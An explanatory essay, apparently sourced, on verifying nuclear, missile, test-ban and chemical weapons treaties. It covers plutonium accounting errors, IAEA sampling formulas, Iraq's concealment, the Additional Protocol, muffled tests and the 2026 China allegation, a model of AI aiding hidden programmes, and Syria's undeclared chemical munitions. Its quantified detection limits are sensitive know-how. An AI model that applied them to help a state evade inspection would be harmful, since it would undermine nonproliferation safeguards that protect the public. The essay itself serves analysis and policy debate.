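Real plants have had large discrepancies. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai where 69 kilograms of plutonium had gone unaccounted for by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the instrument for measuring this had an error of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms. The IAEA could not rule out the loss of a bomb's worth, and asked the operator to cut the equipment open. The operator refused at first but agreed after a campaign group made the dispute public. It then spent $100 million and more than two years bringing the figure below 10 kilograms. At the reprocessing plant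 on the same site, Japan admitted in 2003 that the measured plutonium was 206 kilograms less than the estimated amount in the fuel sent there since 1977. It later attributed all but 59 kilograms to waste and radioactive decay.

Lyman does not claim that anyone stole this plutonium, but a diversion could have produced the same figures. Determining whether one had occurred took years, when the goal was a month.

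### Seals, cameras and more frequent accounts

Defenders of safeguards reply that anyone diverting plutonium would still have to get it out of the building. Early in reprocessing the plutonium is so dilute that one significant quantity would fill thousands of litres of intensely radioactive liquid, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It is more attractive to steal in the later stages, so operators seal the finished plutonium in cans and keep it in heavily guarded stores under camera surveillance. Inspectors also examine the plant during construction to look for hidden pipes, though a large plant has more than 1,000 openings in its radiation shielding, and IAEA experts admitted that they could never entirely rule out a concealed route. But anyone diverting plutonium has to defeat these measures as well as the accounts, so the 264 kilograms overstates what a state could safely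 take. It is hard to say by how much. In 1995 the IAEA's annual reports on how well safeguards had worked, including problems with seals and cameras, were not open to the public.

The reply also relies on near-real-time accounting, in which the operator draws up a balance every day or week instead of once a year. The plant in the example handles about 160 kilograms a week. A 1 percent error on that is 1.6 kilograms, and 3.3 times this is about 5 kilograms, less than a significant quantity. Miller accepted that weekly stocktaking could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But as Lyman points out, emptying and measuring a large plant takes about a week, so an operator who did this weekly would have no time left to run the plant.

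Near-real-time accounting avoids this by estimating the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is running, but these estimates add another error. Thorp, a large British reprocessing plant, could have about 600 kilograms of plutonium in process at once. If the opening and closing estimates each had an independent error of 1 percent, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 28 kilograms. Published calculations gave similar limits. One from 1985 gave about 17 kilograms for a sudden diversion and 24 for a slow one, and another gave 15 to 30. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, some experts thought a limit of 8 kilograms was possible, but nobody had much experience with the method at large plants.

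In 2001, BNFL, which operated the Thorp reprocessing plant, and the European inspectors from Euratom described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak dissolved fuel. According to Lyman, the leak had released 190 kilograms of plutonium by the time staff confirmed it in April 2005, about nine months after it began. That is an average of more than two significant quantities a month. The safeguards department noticed the discrepancy before the safety instruments showed a problem, but only in the eighth month. BNFL then said that its accounts were not designed to track material in near real time.

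The leak is an imperfect test because the liquid collected inside the plant, where the monitors at the exits could not detect it. It was an easy test of the accounting, because nobody was falsifying records and the leak was in the feed to a tank where the operator measured incoming plutonium.

### How many containers to open

Against false records, inspectors need to find a container that holds less than its label claims. They can't open every container in a large store, so they choose some at random. The IAEA uses this formula for the number to check:

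n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of containers, D is the number that are false, and β is the chance inspectors are willing to accept of missing all the false ones.

If ten containers out of 1,000 are false, inspectors have to check 259 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, or 67 to have a 50 percent chance. Sampling helps much less if only one container is false, because inspectors then have to check 950 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

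The IAEA sets D to the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity. The thief would need ten containers if each held 0.8 kilograms of plutonium, but only one if each held 8 kilograms. If, as the critics assume, a small effort is enough to be dangerous, then D is close to one and sampling saves almost no work. Storing dangerous material in many small units would make it much easier to check.

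A thief could also take a little from every container, and a rough measurement would not detect the loss. Inspectors therefore divide the sample among several methods. They use quick tests to find containers that are empty or hold something else, and a smaller number of precise measurements to find those that are slightly short.

### Counting missiles

Missiles come in whole numbers, so a government can't conceal any within a margin of measurement error. But the two governments that limited them were rivals and did their own inspecting. Baker explains that under the INF Treaty, START and New START, each side reported the number, type and location of its restricted weapons, and the other side checked the reports with satellites and visits.

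The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missile, 2,692 in total. Once they were gone, nobody had to count missiles, because finding one banned missile would prove a violation. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. Inspectors also kept constant watch outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, its evidence came from intelligence.

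START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, set limits instead, so the parties had to know how many missiles there were. Under New START they exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, for instance when a missile left the factory or moved to another base. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number, whereas START had required this only for mobile missiles. The numbers made it harder to show inspectors the same missile at two bases or to add an undeclared one to the force. Each side could also compare the notifications with its satellite pictures.

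New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed (ready-for-use) weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it with the warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Ten visits a year are a small sample. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten inspections, each of one missile chosen at random, have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. If only four missiles carry extra warheads, the chance is about 10 percent. Brown's double bind makes these odds tolerable when each side may deploy 1,550 warheads, but ten visits would be far too few if the limit were 20. None of the three treaties counted warheads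 in storage, which Wiesner had expected to be the hard part.

New START produced more than 300 inspections and some 25,000 notifications. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had already used, so it could run no later than February 5, 2026. Without it, neither side has a right to see the other's lists or visit its bases. Each relies mainly on national technical means, which are its own satellites and other remote intelligence. Satellite images can show how many silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads are on each missile. A separate 1988 agreement covers advance notice of long-range missile launches, and Russia said in 2023 that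 it would continue to observe it.

### Was South Africa's declaration complete?

All these checks start from the state's own list, so inspectors can sample every container on it and still miss material the state left off. South Africa gave the IAEA an unusual chance to look for such material. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of highly enriched uranium. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. White minority rule was about to end, and the Office of Technology Assessment describes extreme sensitivity over whether officials had hidden some of the uranium from the inspectors and the incoming government.

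To find out, the IAEA worked out how much the enrichment plant should have produced over almost 15 years. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so whatever goes in must come out in either the product or the waste. If f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste, then

product = feed × (f − w) / (p − w).

Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is about 0.71 percent uranium-235, to make a product that is 90 percent uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.30 percent uranium-235, the plant has made about 457 kilograms of product. If the waste contains 0.35 percent, it has made about 402 kilograms. The 55-kilogram difference contains about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities.

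South Africa had not kept detailed records of how enriched the waste from its uranium enrichment plant was, because the plant's managers cared about output and had no need to account for all the uranium. The plant had also shut down often, once for two years, because of a technical problem peculiar to its process. Anyone who assumed it had run normally would have overestimated its production and concluded that uranium was missing. The inspectors collected the operating records, judged them authentic, allowed for the shutdowns and concluded that South Africa's figures were probably correct.

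The evidence supported only a "probably," even with a government that had already given up its bombs and handed over its records. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that harder inspections need more cooperation. North Korea refused inspectors the extra access they wanted in 1993 and gave them much less to work with.

Inspectors can find uranium missing from a plant's records by reconstructing the plant's history, but only if they know the plant exists. According to an IAEA account, Iraq committed the first breach of a safeguards agreement in secret plants, without falsifying its records of declared material.

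## Finding nuclear sites and tests that nobody declared

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors went to Iraq twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad. These facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq was secretly enriching uranium elsewhere at Tuwaitha and installing a larger plant at Tarmiya, an undeclared site.

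### How inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the programme's value between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5–10 billion and its workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Newspapers had speculated about it for years, but the IAEA had no hard information. If outsiders had a 30 percent chance of discovering a secret project each year, a ten-year project would have less than a 3 percent chance of staying hidden. Iraq may have been very lucky, but more likely the yearly chance of discovery was much lower.

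The inspectors got much stronger powers when Iraq lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its material and equipment for nuclear weapons, and told the IAEA to inspect the country immediately. The first team found Tuwaitha in ruins. Iraqi staff helped the inspectors find the declared reactor fuel, but somebody had stripped the suspicious buildings, wrecked some further after the bombing and covered the traces with debris from elsewhere. Inspectors noticed that Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, had needed a huge supply of electricity. They photographed the buildings there but couldn't tell what they were for.

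Reconnaissance photographs then showed that Iraqis had dug up large discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the team left. Around the same time, the IAEA received information that Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and later abandoned. Veterans of that work studied the pictures from Tarmiya. The discs were magnets, and the second team went to the military camp where Iraq had taken them. Guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment.

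In July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, so comparing exporters' sales with Iraq's reports might have revealed part of the programme earlier. In September, intelligence led inspectors to two buildings in Baghdad that contained papers on bomb design. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for days because the inspectors refused to give the papers back.

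Iraq was still some way from a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* reports that, by Iraq's own account, it had made 640 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 7.2 percent and 685 grams at 3 percent. Together these contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of a significant quantity. Davis and Kay thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material. Iraq had aimed for a first weapon in 1991, but the Federation of American Scientists considered late 1992 the earliest realistic date for one made with Iraqi uranium. According to official findings reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Iraq had made major progress on the weapon itself but still faced significant hurdles.

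Iraq also had a shortcut, because its research reactors used highly enriched uranium from abroad. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make one or two bombs from this fuel. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* puts the earliest completion date in 1991, while experts cited by FAS thought such a project might take 6 to 24 months. The fuel was under safeguards, but inspectors visited six months apart, so on the shortest estimate Iraq could have finished a bomb by the time they next counted the fuel. Baker writes that Iraq dropped the plan after coalition bombing accidentally destroyed equipment it needed.

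### What the IAEA changed

The inspectors missed the secret plants partly because standard safeguards start from the state's own declaration. The IAEA can in theory demand a "special inspection" at other sites, but Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says it has effectively lost this right by hardly ever using it. He counts two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. Kelley, who took part in the inspections of South Africa, Iraq and Libya, explains that such a demand challenges a state's sovereignty and could start a major crisis. The agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary.

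In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol. A state that signs one also has to report uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places with 24 hours' notice. Under such a protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have asked to see it.

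Inspectors may also ask to visit any other location in the country, but the protocol is weaker there. They must first take environmental samples, and may look around or use other instruments only if the samples don't settle the question. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way, for example at a neighbouring site. Signing the protocol is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline, though this may attract attention.

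Inspectors take samples because dust is harder to remove than equipment. Work with uranium leaves microscopic particles on surfaces, which inspectors collect by wiping walls or machinery with a cloth. A laboratory then finds individual particles and measures what share of the uranium in them is uranium-235. If that share is noticeably higher than in natural uranium, somebody enriched it.

Baker describes how the IAEA used this method at three suspected sites in Iran, at least some of which other governments had told it about. It requested access under the Additional Protocol, took samples, and at all three sites found particles of uranium that people had processed, as distinct from the uranium that occurs naturally in soil. Iran struggled to explain the particles when the agency asked. Iran had also said that one location was inactive for a period, but commercial satellite images showed activity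 there. The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, though it could not establish the details. A particle can show that a declaration was incomplete, but not how much material was present or whether anyone meant to build a bomb. The delay between the work and its discovery is also unknown, so the case doesn't show that sampling gives enough warning.

Inspectors can combine samples with evidence from further away. The IAEA began using satellite images only in the 1990s, after its failures. These images can show new buildings and fences, as well as heat, for instance from a roof where snow never settles. Trade records help to test a government's explanations. Syria told the agency that certain material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

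The IAEA used to plan inspections plant by plant, but increasingly it uses a "state-level approach", which considers everything it knows about a country. By the end of 2017 it had prepared 62 such plans. If a country seems to have no plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, for example, inspectors can spend less time on its spent fuel and more on its enrichment plants. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it makes any mistake about hidden plants more serious, because a state with a secret extraction plant would also face weaker checks on the spent fuel it needs.

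Proving that a country has no hidden plants is slow. Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The pandemic was probably not the reason, since the figure for 2019 was 62 of 131.

### Syria, Libya and the role of intelligence

In 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in the Syrian desert. Only afterwards did Western intelligence agencies tell the IAEA that it had been a nuclear reactor and name three other suspicious sites. Syria had no Additional Protocol and left some of the IAEA's questions unanswered, but the IAEA never used its right to a special inspection. Several years later it concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. This was a success by the timing standard, because somebody detected the reactor early enough to destroy it, but the inspectors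 did not help detect it.

Libya bought its programme from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold enrichment technology abroad. According to Kelley, Western intelligence had a good view of these dealings before Libya publicly gave up the programme in late 2003. Yet the agencies were surprised to learn that Libya had also received drawings and instructions for building a bomb. This is a bad sign for controlling knowledge as Joy proposed, because drawings fit in a bag and can be copied, while centrifuges have to travel by ship and need spare parts. Libya was still far from a weapon, because its enrichment programme was failing and it could not use the drawings without enriched uranium.

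These cases are typical. Baker found four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear sites: Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. The investigations in North Korea, Iran and Syria began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Even with special powers from the Security Council, inspectors in Iraq needed the reconnaissance photographs. Baker found no case where the IAEA's ordinary procedures had started the investigation.

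Baker argues that inspectors are needed even when spies find the sites, because other governments have little reason to believe an accusation from a rival's secret service, which won't reveal its methods and may have its own motives. Inspectors can turn a tip into evidence that everyone can examine, or show that it is wrong. Kelley writes that by 2003 inspectors could thoroughly document that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme of any kind. Their accurate finding did not prevent the US invasion because the American government had already made up its mind.

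This dependence on tips also makes detection uneven. Intelligence agencies watch rivals and countries they distrust, and may stay silent about a friendly country. The IAEA has no comparably thorough way of its own to search the world for secret sites.

### Defectors and other insiders

A large programme has many people who could expose it. If each employee independently has a one in 100,000 chance of telling outsiders in a given year, a programme with 27,000 employees has about a 24 percent chance of a leak each year and a 93 percent chance over ten years. With five employees, the chance over ten years is only 0.05 percent. Leaks by insiders should therefore be a serious risk for a state programme but almost no risk for the small groups that Joy feared.

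Iraq kept its programme secret for ten years despite its many employees. Fear probably kept many of them quiet, and a worker who makes magnets need not know what they are for. Inspectors learned much more after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then disclosed the crash programme and led inspectors to documents at a farm. According to FAS, these included several hundred pages on the role of Iraq's intelligence service in the nuclear programme. The defection came more than four years after the war, so it helped complete the history but gave no early warning.

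According to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2011), one source for the IAEA's 2011 report was a foreign scientist who had worked on Iran's programme. The IAEA report also used material from ten member states. It gave substantial evidence of weapons research before 2003 but was much less certain about how much had continued. Insiders can often reveal more about past work than current work, because they know little about what happens after they leave.

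Defectors can also be wrong, or say what their hosts want to hear. In the years before the 2003 invasion, high-ranking Iraqi defectors said that Iraq had kept two completed bomb designs, according to Newswise's undated press release *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb*. A watchdog group repeated this claim and added that Iraq had kept components. The official findings had listed no key nuclear disarmament issues still open in December 1998, and the inspectors of 2003 found no programme. They could have missed a surviving design, but their finding shows that the defectors' claims were poor evidence of an active effort. An insider's statement is most useful when it names a place or document that somebody else can check.

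### Is the detection record as good as it looks?

Baker counts seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None acquired a bomb as a member, and North Korea withdrew before it did so. Baker also finds no state that tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a safeguarded plant. The older safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as Yugoslav research and South Korean purchases abroad.

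The stronger system, with the Additional Protocol, has no known failures but has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying the protocol, and inspectors did discover undeclared activity there. A system that catches only 30 percent of secret programmes would have a 30 percent chance of a perfect record after one case. The protocol may have deterred other states from trying, which would be a greater success than catching them, but the record would be the same if few states had wanted to try.

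Evidence about missile treaties is similarly scarce. The only allegation of serious secret cheating under the INF Treaty, START and New START was the American one about Russia's intermediate-range missile. The United States made the allegation about five years after Russia began developing the missile, and Russia apparently needed another two years to finish testing it. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, but the warning did not stop Russia from deploying the missile.

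All these counts also omit programmes that nobody has discovered. If 80 percent of secret programmes eventually become public, seven known cases suggest that roughly two remain unknown. If only half become public, the same seven cases suggest that another seven remain unknown.

Baker gives two reasons for thinking that few successful programmes remain secret. States usually want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, and neither works unless others know about it. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors did, as happened in South Africa. These are good reasons to believe that no treaty member has secretly built an arsenal, although two of the ten states known to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, were slow to say so. The same reasons apply much less to programmes that stopped halfway, since a government gains no prestige from announcing a failure. We can therefore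 be much more confident that nobody has reached a bomb undetected than we can be in any estimate of the share of attempts that inspectors catch.

Detection also depends partly on luck. Iraq's secret plants came to light because it had invaded Kuwait and lost a war. The Washington Institute thought that Iraq would otherwise probably have had a small nuclear arsenal by the mid-1990s. Safeguards might well then have failed completely for the first time.

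### Secret nuclear tests

A state that wants to be sure its bomb works may test it, and a nuclear explosion is easier to detect from abroad than a laboratory. The 1996 test-ban treaty created an organisation to run a worldwide network of sensor stations, planned to number about 300. Some measure vibrations in the ground, while others pick up sound in the ocean or very low-frequency sound in the air. Analysts can locate an explosion by comparing when its waves reach different stations. A fourth kind of station collects radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear and which analysts trace back towards their source using wind models.

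According to Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the network is meant to detect a one-kiloton explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, at least 90 percent of the time. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests. That record is encouraging but doesn't establish the 90 percent rate, because a network that detects only 61 percent of such explosions would still detect all six about one time in twenty. Baker found one possible violation of an earlier test ban, a suspected explosion in 1979 known as the Vela incident. The evidence is mixed, and the incident happened before the network existed.

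The dispute over muffled tests, which divided American experts during the Cold War, continues. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure spreads over the walls and much less energy goes into the waves. If the cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 50, a 300-ton test looks like a six-ton one, far below the network's one-kiloton goal. Muffling is more useful to an experienced nuclear power than to a beginner, who may not know how large the explosion will be and can't be sure the cavity will contain it.

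In February 2026 the United States accused China of using this method. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's undersecretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. He also said China had been preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the claims "outright lies". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, found no sign of a test in public seismic data for that day, and the test-ban organisation said it had seen no seismic evidence of one.

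Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the pattern of waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so it might have been natural (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The test-ban organisation confirmed that its station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that both were well below the level at which the network reliably detects tests, according to National Herald's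 *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*.

A muffled test would produce a weak signal, but so would a small earthquake, so a weak signal alone can't show which one occurred. The United States may have secret evidence that shows which it was, but other governments can't check it. Inspectors could drill at the site and look for a cavity or radioactive material. The treaty would allow this if 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council agreed, but it isn't in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Even proof of a tiny nuclear explosion might not end the argument. Lewis points out that the treaty doesn't define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small chain reactions.

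The United States has since tried to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. On September 30, 2026, its nuclear security agency set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment as an imitation of a muffled test. Such experiments can narrow the disagreement over how well muffling works.

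The standard of effective verification doesn't require the network to catch every small test. The Pentagon estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, and one test of a few hundred tons would hardly change what it could do in a war. A series of such tests might help it develop new designs, but each additional test would increase the chance that a sensor, a satellite or an insider reveals the programme.

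### Whether AI helps hiders more than finders

All this evidence comes from a period when a secret programme needed many experts and large workshops. Allison and Herzog ask what happens if AI replaces some of the experts and 3D printing some of the workshops, while satellites and data analysis also improve. In their model, finders start with a score of 50 and hiders with a score of 20. The hiders' score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI. The finders' score rises in occasional steps, as detection did when governments reacted to Iraq and Libya.

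The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)),

where the gap is the hiders' score minus the finders'. When the scores are equal, the chance is 55 percent. However far the hiders pull ahead, it never falls below 10 percent. The model assumes one secret attempt somewhere in the world every 20 years on average. In one version, more states try once the hiders have a large lead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

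| Hiders' technology initially doubles every | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more states tempted | Large upgrades, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well against moderate progress but hardly at all against the fastest. If progress were that fast, they would rely more on controlling the technology itself and on reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. They describe their model as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast.

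Most of the results depend on the year in which the hiders overtake the finders. In the model, inspectors catch almost every attempt before that year and miss about 90 percent soon afterwards. With one attempt every 20 years, each later year adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. In the slowest case, the hiders overtake the finders after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years add an expected 0.17 undetected attempts, or a 16 percent chance of at least one.

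The assumptions behind that date are questionable. With a starting gap of minus 30, the formula gives a detection chance of over 99.999 percent, which is hard to believe after Iraq. Allison and Herzog wanted to match the IAEA's goal of 90 percent, but the formula gives that figure only when the finders lead by about five points. They also base their rate of attempts partly on a count of programmes that came to light after 1991, which has the same survivorship problem because it leaves out those still hidden. If half of all programmes stay hidden, the true rate is twice the counted rate.

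The model also assumes that the finders' upgrades are the same whether AI advances slowly or quickly. This favours the hiders, because faster AI should also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. But in the slowest case, large upgrades succeed only because the model stops after ten years. Under the same equations, the hiders would overtake the finders about four months later if the finders made no further improvements.

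How much AI helps someone hiding a weapons program depends on which part of the work it replaces. Allison and Herzog note that the final stages of building a weapon can fit in small laboratories and were always hard to observe, which is why monitors concentrate on the production of uranium and plutonium. Help with bomb design would therefore remove few of the clues inspectors rely on, while smaller, more efficient enrichment plants built with printed parts would remove many more. Iraq had made major progress on its weapon by 1991, but its work at Tuwaitha and Tarmiya had produced only 67 grams of enriched uranium-235.

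## Inspecting chemical plants and destroying chemical weapons

Nuclear inspectors can follow uranium and plutonium because both are rare, but chemical inspectors have to watch an industry that makes poisonous substances in enormous quantities for plastics, pesticides and medicines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, therefore counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. For example, a waterworks can legally hold chlorine that would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the treaty from The Hague.

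### What plants have to declare

Inspectors can check whether the quantity of a chemical fits the owner's stated use, though they can't see what the owner intends. To make the checking manageable, the negotiators put the chemicals that worried them most on three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have modest commercial uses and are either very toxic or a short step from a weapon. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

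A plant has to declare its work once its output passes a threshold, which is lower for more dangerous chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 tonnes a year. For most Schedule 2 chemicals it is one tonne, and for the most toxic of them it is 100 kilograms or one kilogram. For Schedule 1, a laboratory doing medical or similar research has to declare its work once it makes more than 100 grams a year, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention in Accordance with Article VI*. Large makers of many unlisted organic chemicals also have to declare their work, because their equipment might be suitable for making weapons.

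Inspectors visit declared plants to check the figures and look for signs of chemicals that should not be there. They may take samples, which the OPCW can send to independent laboratories. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the approved list. Sampling works much as it does with uranium dust, because chemical agents leave behind compounds that can identify them after they decay.

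The weak point of chemical inspections is coverage. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people. If 5,000 plants were open to inspection and inspectors visited 240 of them a year at random, a plant that secretly made weapons for five years would have about a 22 percent chance of a visit, and the inspectors would still have to notice the weapons production. Routine inspections mostly check that honest declarations are accurate, and they never reach undeclared sites.

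### Twenty-six years of destruction

Declared weapons are much easier to deal with than declared factories, since nobody has to work out what they are for. A state must list its weapons, with their quantities and exact locations, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that state. Inspectors check the list on site, and the state may then move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Inspectors and their instruments monitor the plant while it operates, so the state can't keep a shell it has reported as destroyed.

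On July 7, 2023, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile. It was the last possessor state to finish, and the OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members had declared, 72,304.34 tonnes in total. This took 26 years, although the treaty had given its original members ten, with extensions possible until 2012. The American programme began before the treaty and lasted more than 30 years, according to VOA. Its cost is usually estimated at around $40 billion.

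Missing the destruction deadline by more than a decade was a breach, but not a dangerous one, because inspectors knew where the remaining weapons were. The more serious limitation is that the OPCW can confirm only that states destroyed all the weapons they declared, and nobody knows what share of their stockpiles that was. Four states (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and so have declared nothing.

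### What Syria left out

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reports that at least ten rockets killed more than 1,400 civilians. The United States threatened air strikes, and Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention on September 14 to avert them. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and 27 production facilities.

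A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed Syria's declared chemicals from the country by the middle of 2014, during the civil war. No state wanted to destroy the most dangerous ones on its own soil, so about 600 tonnes went to an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, whose crew neutralised them in the Mediterranean. Other countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors eventually confirmed that all 27 production facilities had been destroyed.

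The OPCW's staff quickly found that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They have raised 26 problems with it since 2014, of which only seven are resolved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involve possibly large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria never declared or whose fate nobody has verified. Chemical attacks also continued, including attacks on the town of Ltamenah on three days within a week in March 2017, which investigators later attributed to the Syrian air force. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had, and Syria did nothing. Assad's government always denied using chemical weapons. Islamic State, which no treaty could have bound, also used them during the war, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons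 found in Syria* (2026).

Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria's new government invited the inspectors in. The inspectors had a list of more than 100 undeclared sites that might have been part of the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20, interviewed former weapons experts and collected dozens of boxes of documents. At one site they sampled decaying, buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. A second round of samples contained another agent.

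The largest find came in May 2026, when a team searching northern coastal and central parts of Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those dropped on Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those fired at Ghouta. Syrian teams had also found ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing it, and the authorities had arrested 18 people. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By late November the government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and inspectors had found more equipment that was probably for making or using chemical weapons.

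Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the discoveries to years of work by OPCW officials (Guldogan, 2026, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*). She also praised the new government, whose part was probably decisive. The inspectors had known for about a decade that something was missing, but they found the bombs only after a revolution. Similarly, inspectors in South Africa learned the full story of the country's uranium only when its rulers were leaving power.

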